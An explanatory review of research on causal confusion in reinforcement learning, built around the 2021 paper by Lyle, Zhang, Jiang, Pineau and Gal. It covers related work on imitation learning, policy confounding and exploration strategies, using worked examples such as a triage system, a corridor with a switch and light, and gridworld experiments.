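# Minqi Jiang's co-authored work on causal confusion and robust exploration

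## What is causal confusion, and what did the 2021 paper set out to show?

Causal confusion is an error in which a machine learning system learns to base its decisions on something that accompanies the real cause of success in its training data. The system makes mistakes when the two no longer occur together. Researchers first described the error in 2019, in systems that copy an expert. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (2021) that it can also affect systems that learn by trial and error, and they proposed a way of exploring that reduces it.

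Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, retell an example from that paper. A medical system decides which patients need urgent care. In its experience, arm pain and heart attacks occur together, so it comes to rely on arm pain. When a patient arrives with a minor arm injury, the system recommends emergency treatment. The link between arm pain and urgency is a spurious correlation. It appears in the data because heart attacks cause arm pain and need urgent care, but arm pain itself doesn't make a case urgent.

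Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, the "agent", by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The standard model of an RL task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. In a triage task the patient's recorded features would make up the state, urgent and routine care would be the actions, and the reward would be high when the care suited the illness. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action $a$ in a state $s$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

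$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $t$ counts time steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, if it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this sum refers to causes. Suppose that the patients with arm pain in the training data are exactly the patients with heart attacks. The policies "urgent care for heart attacks" and "urgent care for arm pain" then choose the same action for every patient and earn the same reward, so the data give the agent no reason to prefer the first. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern as one in which a reward R depends on an event Y and not on an event X, but X and Y keep occurring together and the agent credits both. This can happen even when the correlation is imperfect, because the usual training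 procedure for neural networks adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error. Any feature that helps reduce the error on most of the data can end up in the policy, even if it misleads on the rest.

As long as the correlation holds, the confused agent scores as well as one that has learned the task itself. It fails under distribution shift, when later situations differ from those in training. In the triage example, the patient with the injured arm is a small distribution shift.

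The source of the data also matters. In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's past records, usually produced by some other policy. In online RL, the agent acts, observes what follows and learns as it goes, so its own policy (or a variant of it) also collects the data. This lets an online agent explore, which means taking actions to gain information and not only immediate reward. An offline agent can't explore, so if its records contain no minor arm injuries, it will never see one.

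### Imitation learners that saw more and did worse

The idea of causal confusion comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, a model receives what the expert saw and learns to predict what the expert did, without using rewards. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) noticed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that extra information could make such models worse.

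Their example compares two models trained to imitate an expert driver. Model A receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, while model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

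De Haan and colleagues, who mostly call the effect "causal misidentification", trace it to the way actions unfold in time. The previous state and action influence everything the model can see now, as well as what the expert does next. They are confounders, common influences that make two things vary together although neither causes the other. When the imitator starts driving, its own actions replace the expert's and the old correlations shift. This is a distribution shift even if the roads and weather stay the same.

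To test this explanation, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the observations in five standard control tasks, three of them Atari games. In Pong, one group of networks learned from the ordinary screen, two consecutive frames at a time, while the other saw the same frames with a small number in the corner that encoded the previous action. Both groups had the same architecture and demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs at each of several dataset sizes. The networks with the extra number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when they played the game themselves. Across the tasks, the networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

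De Haan and colleagues also reprint driving results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in a near-photorealistic video game with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policies with the record had lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but covered roughly half the distance, 144.92 against 268.95, and needed an average of 2.94 human interventions against 1.30. They also collided more often, 6.49 times against 3.38, but that difference is uncertain given the spreads of ±5.72 and ±2.55. Wang and colleagues had not attributed the gap to causal confusion in particular, and the results are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others. The Pong experiment is cleaner evidence because its two conditions differed only in the number in the corner of the screen.

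The remedy has two stages, and MountainCar, the smallest of the five tasks, shows how they work. A weak car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. With the extra information the state has three entries: position, speed and previous action. Each entry either is or is not a cause of the expert's choice, which leaves $2^3 = 8$ candidate causal models. A vector $G$ of ones and zeros stands for each candidate, and the right one is (1, 1, 0). In the first stage the researchers train a single network on all the candidates at once. For each training example they draw a $G$ at random, blank out the entries that $G$ marks with a zero, and give the network both the masked state and $G$ itself:

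$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\, G]),$$

where $X$ is the state and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The result is eight policies in one network, each relying on a different set of supposed causes.

Demonstrations alone cannot in general settle which candidate is right. The second stage therefore uses interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set its value and watch what follows, instead of observing it in its usual company; someone who switched the brake light on by hand would soon see that the expert does not brake in response. De Haan and colleagues get at this information in two ways:

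- **Acting.** The system picks a candidate $G$, runs its policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on these totals estimates how much each entry of $G$ helps or hurts, and candidates with better estimates come up more often in later episodes. The most probable candidate wins.
- **Asking an expert.** The system collects states by running a mixture of the candidate policies, selects the states where the candidates disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. The candidate that best fits the answers wins.

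With the regression, the system doesn't have to try every candidate, which would soon become impractical. For Pong, the researchers compressed each observation into 30 numbers, which gives $2^{30}$ candidates, or more than a billion.

Acting worked well in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After tens of episodes, the system performed nearly as well as a learner without the misleading entry, and the researchers confirmed that it had chosen the correct causal model. A rival method, generative adversarial imitation learning, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries closed only part of the gap in these two tasks, but they required far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard technique that keeps asking the expert about the states an imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on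 Hopper. The queries did not help in the Atari games, and the researchers suggest this may be because agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

The method assumes that each entry of the state describes one separate factor, which is a weakness for anything with a camera. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's state so that every entry mixed all three factors, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of acting, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries (closer to zero is better). Gajcin and Dusparic also object that the method assumes the same causes throughout a task. In the triage example, arm pain should not affect the decision about a patient with a heart attack, but it is important in deciding how to treat an injured arm, and no single mask over the features can express both.

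### From copying an expert to learning by trial and error

In these experiments, the confusion arose in systems that learned without acting, and letting them act removed much of it. Lyle and colleagues reported that online RL agents, which act from the start and see the reward for what they do, can also become confused if their exploration leaves the wrong gaps in their data. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), Schulte and Poupart later defended a position close to the view that such agents are at little risk of confusion, because no hidden confounder influences both an agent's own exploratory actions and its rewards.

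The paper's five authors are Clare Lyle, Amy Zhang, Minqi Jiang, Joelle Pineau and Yarin Gal, in that order. They presented it on 7 May 2021 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. The workshop's subject was self-supervision, in which an agent learns by making predictions about its environment, and it took short submissions of four pages and long ones of eight. The programme, ICLR's *Self-supervision for Reinforcement Learning (SSL-RL)* (2021), lists 30 accepted papers, and this one is among the 25 posters. The account of the paper given here rests on its two published abstracts and on later papers that cite it. Its main claims are these:

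- Causal confusion can occur in online RL.
- One can state formally, for an MDP, the problem of identifying which features are causes.
- The data collection policy plays a central part in whether an agent identifies and avoids spurious correlations.
- Under insufficient exploration many RL algorithms become confused, including some with PAC-MDP guarantees, which are mathematical assurances that an algorithm will very probably act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps.
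- A "robust exploration strategy", with which the agent tests causal hypotheses by interacting with its environment, avoids confusion better than the best existing methods and improves robustness and generalization in a range of tasks.

The two abstracts of *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (2021) make nearly the same claims but introduce them differently. The version on ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, describes the result as "contrary to popular belief" and adds that causal confusion can lead to "catastrophic failure under even mild forms of distribution shift". The version on the website of Lyle and colleagues' Oxford research group contains neither phrase. It mentions earlier studies of causal confusion in imitation learning and in settings with latent confounders, which are shared influences that the agent cannot observe,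 and presents the paper as extending this research to online RL. The ML Anthology version is probably earlier, because its author is listed as "Anonymous" and the workshop asked for anonymized submissions.

A single online agent that relies on a spurious correlation is enough to prove that causal confusion extends to online RL. To show that agents fail catastrophically under mild shift, a paper also needs to measure the drop in performance and give some account of how mild the shift was.

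Gajcin and Dusparic describe the 2021 paper's remedy for causal confusion as targeted exploration that forces the agent into states that challenge the correlations it may have learned. Gupta and colleagues based one of their test environments on a traffic gridworld that they credit to the paper. In their version, the agent is a vehicle on a small grid that starts behind other vehicles and has to pass a traffic light to reach a goal square. The light stays green in most episodes, and when it turns red the agent is usually waiting behind another vehicle. The agent can therefore do well by copying the vehicle in front without learning what the light means, but this fails when it is first in the queue at a red light.

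## Why can an agent that gathers its own data still be confused?

An agent that chooses its own actions is running experiments, and experiments are the standard way to separate causes from mere correlates. The preprint *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* makes this objection precise by comparing two probabilities. $P(R \mid a, s)$ is the probability of reward $R$ among the recorded cases in which someone took action $a$ in state $s$. $P(R \mid do(a), s)$ is the probability of $R$ after an intervention that sets the action to $a$ in state $s$. The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

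A football example in the preprint shows how the two probabilities can differ. A player and the opposing goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unhealthy. A coach studies match records that contain positions and shots but not the player's health. Half of the recorded shots from close range go in, because a player who shoots must be healthy. If the coach now orders a player near the goal to shoot, the chance of scoring is only 1/4, since this player may be unhealthy. The player's health is a hidden confounder in the coach's data, but it isn't hidden from the player. A healthy player near the goal knows that the chance of scoring is 1/2 whether they chose to shoot or were told to.

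The general condition is that the learner observes every direct cause of the actions in its data. The proof rests on a cancellation. One can write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. An intervention on the action deletes a single factor, the probability of $a$ given the causes of $a$. If $s$ already fixes those causes, this factor is a constant that appears both above and below the line in $P(R \mid a, s)$, so deleting it changes nothing:

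$$P(R \mid do(a), s) = P(R \mid a, s).$$

The same holds for the next state, and therefore for the expected total reward, which builds up step by step from rewards and transitions.

An online agent meets the condition because its actions depend only on its own observations and perhaps a random number. In the published version of *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) state the condition differently. The learner must be able to execute the policy that generated the data, which requires all the observations that policy used. This holds for online exploration but not for learning from a demonstrator who sees more than the learner.

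### Rules that fit the same experience

The theorem is about how to interpret data the agent already has. Lyle and colleagues trace the problem to the data collection policy, which determines what data the agent gets.

A simple reconstruction of the idea, which may differ from their own formal statement, runs as follows. Let a causal hypothesis $h$ assign a reward and a distribution over next states to every state and action. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a policy $\pi$ if they agree wherever $\pi$ goes:

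$$h_1(s,a) = h_2(s,a) \quad \text{for every } (s,a) \text{ that } \pi \text{ visits with positive probability.}$$

Every dataset that $\pi$ can produce is then equally probable under both hypotheses. Collecting more data with the same policy doesn't help.

Take an invented example. An agent walks down a corridor past a switch $S$ and a light $L$ to a button. Pressing the button earns 1 if the switch is on and loses 1 if it is off, and walking past earns nothing. The light has no effect on the reward. On the usual route the light is on exactly when the switch is on, but a detour leads through a side room with a control that changes the light alone. The agent has tried the button many times, always on the usual route. Four rules for when pressing pays fit everything it has seen:

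| Switch, light | Seen on usual route? | "S" (true) | "L" | "S and L" | "S or L" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| off, off | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| on, off | no | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| off, on | no | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

One press with the switch on and the light off would eliminate "L" and "S and L". The agent would still need a press with the switch off and the light on to eliminate "S or L".

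Occasional random exploration may not supply either. If the agent leaves its route in 1% of episodes, independently each time, the probability that it never does so in 100 episodes is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. After 500 episodes that probability is below 1%, but still only about one episode in a hundred includes a detour, and a network that follows the light makes errors only on those detours.

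The theorem still holds in the state with the switch on and the light off, where $P(R \mid do(\text{press}), s)$ and $P(R \mid \text{press}, s)$ are equal. But the agent has never pressed the button in that state, so it has no data from which to estimate either one. Estimating them from data requires that the agent sometimes press the button there, a condition statisticians call positivity, or overlap. A neural network produces an estimate anyway, which depends on which features happened to gain weight during training.

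The theorem also concerns interventions on the action, whereas causal confusion concerns the features of the state. An agent can know exactly what pressing does when the switch and light are both on without knowing which of the two matters. To find out, it would need to learn the effect of $do(L = \text{off})$ with the switch left alone. The two positions are thus less opposed than they look, because Schulte and Poupart's proof does not rule out errors caused by gaps in the agent's experience, which are a different source of error from hidden confounders.

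### Why near-optimal behaviour is no protection

The claim by Lyle and colleagues that even algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees become confused sounds surprising, since these are among the firmest guarantees in the field. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm then follows a policy that is worse than optimal by more than $\varepsilon$,

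$$V^{\pi_t}(s_t) < V^{*}(s_t) - \varepsilon,$$

on only a limited number of steps. Here $V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from the current state under the agent's current policy, and $V^{*}(s_t)$ is the best achievable. The limit grows no faster than a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Each $s_t$ in this definition is a state the agent reaches in the training task. In the corridor, an agent that follows the light earns as much reward as one that follows the switch, so both satisfy the guarantee equally well.

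Algorithms of this kind do explore, often by treating any action they have rarely tried as if it gave the maximum reward. But they can skip places where even the best possible outcome is worth too little once discounted for the steps needed to get there. Suppose the detour takes 20 steps, the agent could gain at most 1 in total afterwards, and $\gamma = 0.8$. Seen from the start, the detour is worth at most $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.012. An algorithm with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ can therefore ignore the side room forever and keep its guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover how the agent will perform if someone stops the training and starts it in the side room.

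### Correlations that come from the agent's habits

The corridor example took the agent's route as given. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* how an agent can produce such a route, and the misleading correlation that comes with it, by learning to do its task well. They call this policy confounding.

Their main example is a small maze with two goals, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal gives a reward of +1. The other goal gives -1, and each step gives -0.1. The agent always sees its location and can remember the signal. While it moves at random, it needs both the signal and its location to predict the reward at the end. Once it settles on an upper path for green and a lower path for purple, its location alone reveals which signal it saw. It can then forget the signal and still score perfectly, as long as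 nothing pushes it off its path.

The formal definition uses the do-operator again, but this time applies it to what the agent perceives. A state representation $\Phi$ keeps some of the observed variables and drops the rest. The policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probability of what the agent perceives next. On the left is the reward in the states that $\pi$ visits. On the right are all states that look the same under $\Phi$, visited or not. An agent that arrives at the green goal by its usual path always earns +1. An agent that someone places there may earn +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour. The signal now plays the part of the player's health in the coach's records. It influences both the agent's location and its reward, and the representation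 leaves it out.

Suau and colleagues prove that a policy confounds the agent's representation whenever it lets the agent use fewer variables than the whole task requires. They argue by contradiction. If observing and intervening gave the same predictions, the smaller set of variables would predict rewards and transitions in every state, including unvisited ones, so the task would not require the larger set.

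They tested two standard algorithms in three gridworlds, averaging over ten random seeds. PPO is an on-policy method, which means that it learns only from data collected by its current policy. DQN is off-policy: it stores past experience in a "replay buffer" and keeps learning from it. Each gridworld had a training version and a version that forced the agent off its usual path:

- **Frozen T-Maze** is the maze with the coloured signal. In the test, ice in the middle makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one and vice versa.
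- **Key2Door** is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. In training the agent starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts close to the door without it.
- **Diversion** is a grid of two rows and seven columns in which the best path stays in the top row. In the test a sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

In all three, PPO's test scores rose with its training scores, then fell as the agent committed to one path. DQN performed optimally in both versions. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN kept its test performance with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but declined when the buffer held only the latest 10,000, presumably because experiences from recent, very similar policies had filled it. Keeping 10% of actions random fixed this.

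These results fit the idea that narrow data cause the failure, and a further test suggests how. The researchers fed the PPO policy the same observations with the signal switched from green to purple and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Early in training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, the agent had learned to use this causal signal near the end of the maze, where the switch had a large effect. By 100,000 steps, it had stopped using the signal there, while the signal's influence at the starting cell had grown.

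Diversion is the most informative of the three for the dispute with Schulte and Poupart. The agent sees its row and column at every step, so nothing is hidden, and PPO learns from its own current behaviour. The theorem's conditions therefore hold, yet the agent still fails. The change was also mild in that the agent could have entered the bottom row at any time during training.

Suau and colleagues add that an agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table avoids policy confounding, because it doesn't merge states that look alike. This complicates the claim about PAC-MDP algorithms, many of which use such tables. An agent using a table can't extend the rule "follow the light" to a state it has never visited, so it would act on the table's initial value for that state. It would have failed to identify the cause, but it wouldn't be relying on the wrong one. The abstracts of the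 2021 paper don't distinguish between these two failures.

The gridworlds are tiny, and the researchers built them to expose the problem. For larger tasks they point to earlier reports, including Atari agents that score well by memorising sequences of actions, agents that take cues from a game's timer or background clouds, and simulated robots that do badly when they start from another policy's postures. Policy confounding would explain all of these, but the researchers who reported them offered various explanations and did not set out to test this one.

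### Why PPO failed, and what changed when one step was left out

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, traces part of PPO's failure to a detail of its usual implementation. Methods like PPO make an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. One possible measure is the Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. Most implementations instead use the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the situation. Researchers introduced it to make learning less noisy. Suau shows that if the average runs over all states that look the same under $\Phi$, the advantage equals

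$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P^{\pi}(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr),$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the average Q-value of the other state-action pairs that $\Phi$ lumps together with this one. The first factor shrinks the updates from common pairs and leaves those from rare pairs nearly at full size.

To see the effect in the Key2Door task, suppose that the agent considers only its location and is standing next to the door. It has the key on 83.2% of such occasions under a random policy and on 99.9% under a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time. Moving right with the key has a Q-value of 1 under both policies, but its advantage falls from 0.305 under the first to 0.006 under the second. Moving right without the key has a Q-value of 0, so training on Q-values does not directly discourage it. Its advantage falls from −0.695 to −0.994, so training on advantages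 strongly discourages it.

PPO normally uses advantages but still failed in the earlier experiments. Suau suspected that this was because most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch of data, which removes the useful difference in size. PPO without this step did well in the test versions of all three gridworlds, while PPO trained on Q-values did poorly. In Key2Door, putting the rescaling back made the agent fail again. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

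On-policy learning is therefore less vulnerable to policy confounding than the first experiments suggested. The new results come from the same three gridworlds, though, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks. The formula also limits the benefit, because the advantage can give more weight to a rare experience but not to one that never occurs. It would not help the 37% of agents in the corridor example that never leave their route in 100 episodes.

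### Correlations that the environment supplies

Designers can also build a spurious correlation into the training environment, as da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in Study A, the first experiment in their survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*. The experiment uses CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and scores a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. They added eight features to the four physical measurements of the cart and pole. The added features encoded the best action during training but became pure noise in the test. Standard PPO received all twelve features, while a version called CausalPPO received only the four physical ones.

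| Version of CartPole | Standard PPO, training | Standard PPO, test | Loss | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 96% | 500 | 500 |
| Pole twice as long | 460 | 23 | 95% | 487 | 487 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 97% | 346 | 347 |

The survey reports a loss of 96–97%, although the figure for the long pole works out at 95%. An online agent with excellent training scores had become almost useless. But the shift was severe, because two thirds of the agent's inputs had reliably indicated the right answer and then became noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such an agent can fail catastrophically, but weak evidence that it would fail under a mild shift. CausalPPO's success does not show that an agent can discover the causes for itself, because da Costa Cunha and colleagues removed the misleading features by hand.

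Study A and the Frozen T-Maze both involve spurious correlations in online learning, but they differ in what sustains the correlation. If the agent in the maze acted at random, its location would soon stop revealing the signal, so the correlation depends on the agent's policy. In Study A, the extra features would still encode the best action however the agent acted. Key2Door is in between. A randomly moving agent already has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the cell by the door because of the layout and the starting position, and a good policy raises this to 99.9%.

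The diagnosis by Lyle and colleagues applies most directly to correlations that arise from how the agent usually acts, since a different data collection policy would reach states where those correlations break. In Study A, "follow the extra features" and "respond to the pole" produce the same action in every state available in training, so no data collection policy could distinguish them there.

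## How can exploration resolve the confusion, and does it work?

If an agent's behavior leaves gaps in its data, the natural remedy is to send it into situations where a suspect correlation might not hold. Lyle and colleagues propose doing this with an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses. Their abstracts don't include the tasks, the methods it outperformed, or any scores. The case for the remedy therefore rests mostly on its logic and on other researchers' tests of similar ideas.

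### Choosing the visits that separate the rules

In the corridor, four rules for when pressing the button gives a reward fit everything the agent has seen on its usual route: the switch is on, the light is on, both are on, or at least one is on. On the detour, the agent can tell these rules apart by pressing the button once with only the switch on and once with only the light on.

Each of the four rules predicts a different pair of results for these two presses, so together they identify the true rule. If the rules are equally likely at the start, the agent needs $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information to identify the true one. Each of these presses provides one bit, whereas another press on the usual route provides none.

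An agent sees both combinations much sooner if it takes the detour on purpose. Assume that the switch is on in half of all episodes and that every detour ends with the agent changing the light and pressing the button. An agent that takes the detour on purpose in every episode needs three episodes on average to see both combinations, while one that takes it at random in 1% of episodes needs 300. The random agent waits about 100 episodes for its first detour and another 200 for one with the switch in the other position.

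Most exploration methods add a bonus to the task reward rather than aiming at particular hypotheses. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) lists bonuses for novelty, errors in predicting what happens next, uncertainty and disagreement between models. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy (2022) objects that existing methods often rely on measures of the state and ignore causal structure.

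The objection matters most when the environment has many irrelevant variations. If ten tiles on the corridor wall are each black or white at random, every combination of switch and light has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions. A bonus for rarely seen states rewards the agent for visiting all of them, including those on the usual route, where the four rules agree. An agent that looks for disagreement between the rules can ignore the tiles. In a small environment the two approaches differ less, because an agent that seeks novelty soon visits every state.

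The result also depends on which rules the agent considers. If the reward really depends on a valve that is open whenever the switch is on, and the agent has never considered the valve, both tests will favour "S" and the agent will stop looking. A longer list of rules guards against this but can require far more tests. With ten on-off features that always agree on the usual route, the agent has never seen 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations. If any rule is possible, the agent has to test each of those combinations. If it can assume that exactly one feature matters, and can set the features as it likes, four tests are enough, because each can rule out about half of the remaining candidates.

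### Paying an agent to find errors in its model

Shortly before the 2021 paper, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon described a complete method of this kind in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020). An agent collects data, and a separate program fits a causal model that predicts each feature of the environment from the features one step earlier. The program then designs a reward that encourages behaviour likely to expose mistakes in the model. The agent trains on this reward, its new behaviour produces new data, and the cycle repeats.

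The goal is a causal graph $G$ that does as well as possible on the data least favourable to it:

$$G^{*} = \arg\min_{G} \max_{\pi} L_{\pi}(G),$$

where $L_{\pi}(G)$ is the model's expected squared prediction error when policy $\pi$ collects the data.

An example from the paper shows why the maximum over policies matters. A reward is available in two places, one a single step from the start and the other at the end of a long run of correct moves, where any wrong move sends the agent back. Feature $f_1$ marks both places but is missing with probability $p$. Feature $f_2$ marks only the near place and is never missing there. With ten intermediate states, a random policy reaches the far place in about one episode in a thousand. If $p = 5\%$, a learner that must choose one feature makes fewer errors with $f_2$, and collecting more random data does not change that. A policy that always heads for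 the far place reverses the ranking, because $f_2$ is then wrong every time and $f_1$ only 5% of the time.

Volodin and colleagues also prove that a random policy is enough to resolve the confusion when some causal graph fits all the data perfectly and the learner can always find the best fit, although this may take too long in practice. Deliberate intervention is most useful when the true cause is a noisy predictor and the states that would reveal it are hard to reach by chance.

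They compared three ways to design the reward. The "Loss" method rewards the agent in proportion to the model's prediction error. The "Edge" method picks a supposed influence of $f_i$ on $f_j$ and gives a reward of $f_i - f_j$, so the agent tries to raise the supposed cause while keeping the effect low. The "Node" method rewards the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while changing little else.

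The researchers tested the agent in small gridworlds where it has to eat to stay alive and collects keys to open chests. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so the model tends to treat holding a key as a cause of better health. The researchers also added false sightings of food, which made the true cause a noisy predictor. To correct the model, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without holding a key.

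Ordinary behaviour was enough to recover the true graph in the third layout, which placed all items at random. In the other two layouts, a random policy and a policy trained on the normal reward almost never recovered it, while the interventions recovered it more often. In the larger of these, a 10×10 grid, the program never found the correct graph without interventions. The Loss method did best on the smaller layout. The Edge and Node methods had to pick the right thing to test, and they stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew.

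This is direct evidence that deliberate tests can remove a spurious correlation that ordinary behaviour leaves in place. But Volodin and colleagues measured whether the graph was correct, not whether an agent using it would cope better with a distribution shift. They also hand-wrote the function that turns the screen into features, and added useful combinations of features so that a linear model would work.

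Later methods often have similar advantages. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, simulated a communication network in which one fault sets off a chain of alarms. Their agent intervenes on an alarm and estimates how much the others change. It uses these estimates to work out which faults come first, then limits its actions to likely root causes. It learned the best policy faster than standard methods. The method's guarantee assumes that the state divides into separate variables, that there are no hidden confounders, and that the agent can intervene on each variable. The researchers built their own simulator because they knew of no public benchmark that allowed such direct interventions.

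Nguyen, Le and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that such assumptions are often unrealistic. Their method uses an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input, to identify important steps in the agent's experience. It then builds a causal graph from those steps and steers the agent towards those that most affect success. The method doesn't need a ready-made list of variables, but it directs exploration towards completing the task rather than testing a doubtful correlation.

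Wang (2026), in *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, describes a bonus for causing new interactions between objects, which also relies on a given list of state factors. Wang's more recent work tries to learn the factors from video, but the model tends to merge objects into one factor when they move in similar or correlated ways and few factors are available. In the corridor, an agent that has only ever seen the switch and the light change together might merge them too, and then it could not represent the hypothesis that only one of them matters.

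### Picking out the informative cases in existing data

Exploration can help only if the learner makes good use of the revealing experiences. Gupta and colleagues tested this in offline RL, with datasets that already contained a few cases that break the correlation. They compared uniform sampling, which is equally likely to pick any recorded step for training, with active sampling, which favours steps that seem informative.

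They scored the steps by the size of the agent's prediction error, or by how much an ensemble of networks, trained in parallel on the same data, disagreed about the advantage of an action. High disagreement suggests that the data are not yet sufficient to determine that advantage.

In the traffic gridworld, the researchers added a tile that flashed yellow whenever the vehicle in front was stopped or blocked. A policy that followed the tile chose the best action for 98% of the recorded steps. They then tested agents in four scenarios, three of which were rare in the 7,000 training episodes. With uniform sampling, the agent that saw the tile needed four times as many training steps to reach the solution found by an agent without it, but with active sampling the tile caused little delay. The ensemble also disagreed strongly on steps that showed the tile was an unreliable guide. After one pass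 through the data, steps in which the recorded driver moved forward despite a yellow tile ranked around the 98th percentile for disagreement.

The second task was a maze with the goal in the top right corner in 6,000 episodes and at a random location in 200. Active sampling matched uniform sampling's best result in half the training steps, but both ended up with similar scores. The third was Enduro, an Atari racing game, with the previous action displayed on the screen. Active sampling also led to a better final result here, with a reward about 40% higher. Even with only 70% of the data, it still beat uniform sampling with all of it.

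Uniform sampling also reduced confusion in these experiments, but more slowly. This suggests that networks can correct a spurious rule if they train for long enough on data that contain the exceptions, so much of the benefit of choosing cases well is speed. Gupta and colleagues displayed previous actions in 20 Atari games and found that this caused confusion in only a few. Yarin Gal co-wrote both this study and the 2021 paper, so the support is not fully independent.

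### Broad exploration and new situations

A larger body of research concerns whether exploration in general helps agents cope with unfamiliar situations. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) give a simple demonstration in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. (The first author is Yiding Jiang, not Minqi Jiang.) During training, an agent on a 5×5 grid always starts in one corner and has to reach a goal in an adjacent corner. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

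One agent mostly took the action it rated best and sometimes a random one. The other chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, $t$ is the total number of steps so far, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both quickly learned the best route from the usual start. Over 100 runs, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while the other did much worse and its results varied widely.

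This experiment is more about ignorance than causal confusion. Both agents used tables of values, so neither could mistake one feature for another. *Explore-Go* (2024) adds that the agent could have reached the new starting square during training, so exploration let it practise in the test situation.

For larger tasks, Jiang and colleagues developed a method called EDE. It trains an ensemble whose networks each predict a range of possible total rewards, divided into quantiles $\theta_j$. The agent explores where the networks disagree about the same quantile:

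$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{j}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\,\theta_j(s,a)\bigr].$$

Suppose two networks both predict that an action will randomly earn either 0 or 10. Because they agree, the measure is zero, and there is nothing to learn by trying again. If one network predicts a certain 0 and the other a certain 10, the measure is 25, and a trial would show which is right. A bonus for raw prediction error, like the Loss method's reward, doesn't distinguish these cases and can draw an agent towards pure noise. But like any list of hypotheses, an ensemble can leave out the right answer. If every network has learned to follow the light, they will agree about the button even where they are all wrong.

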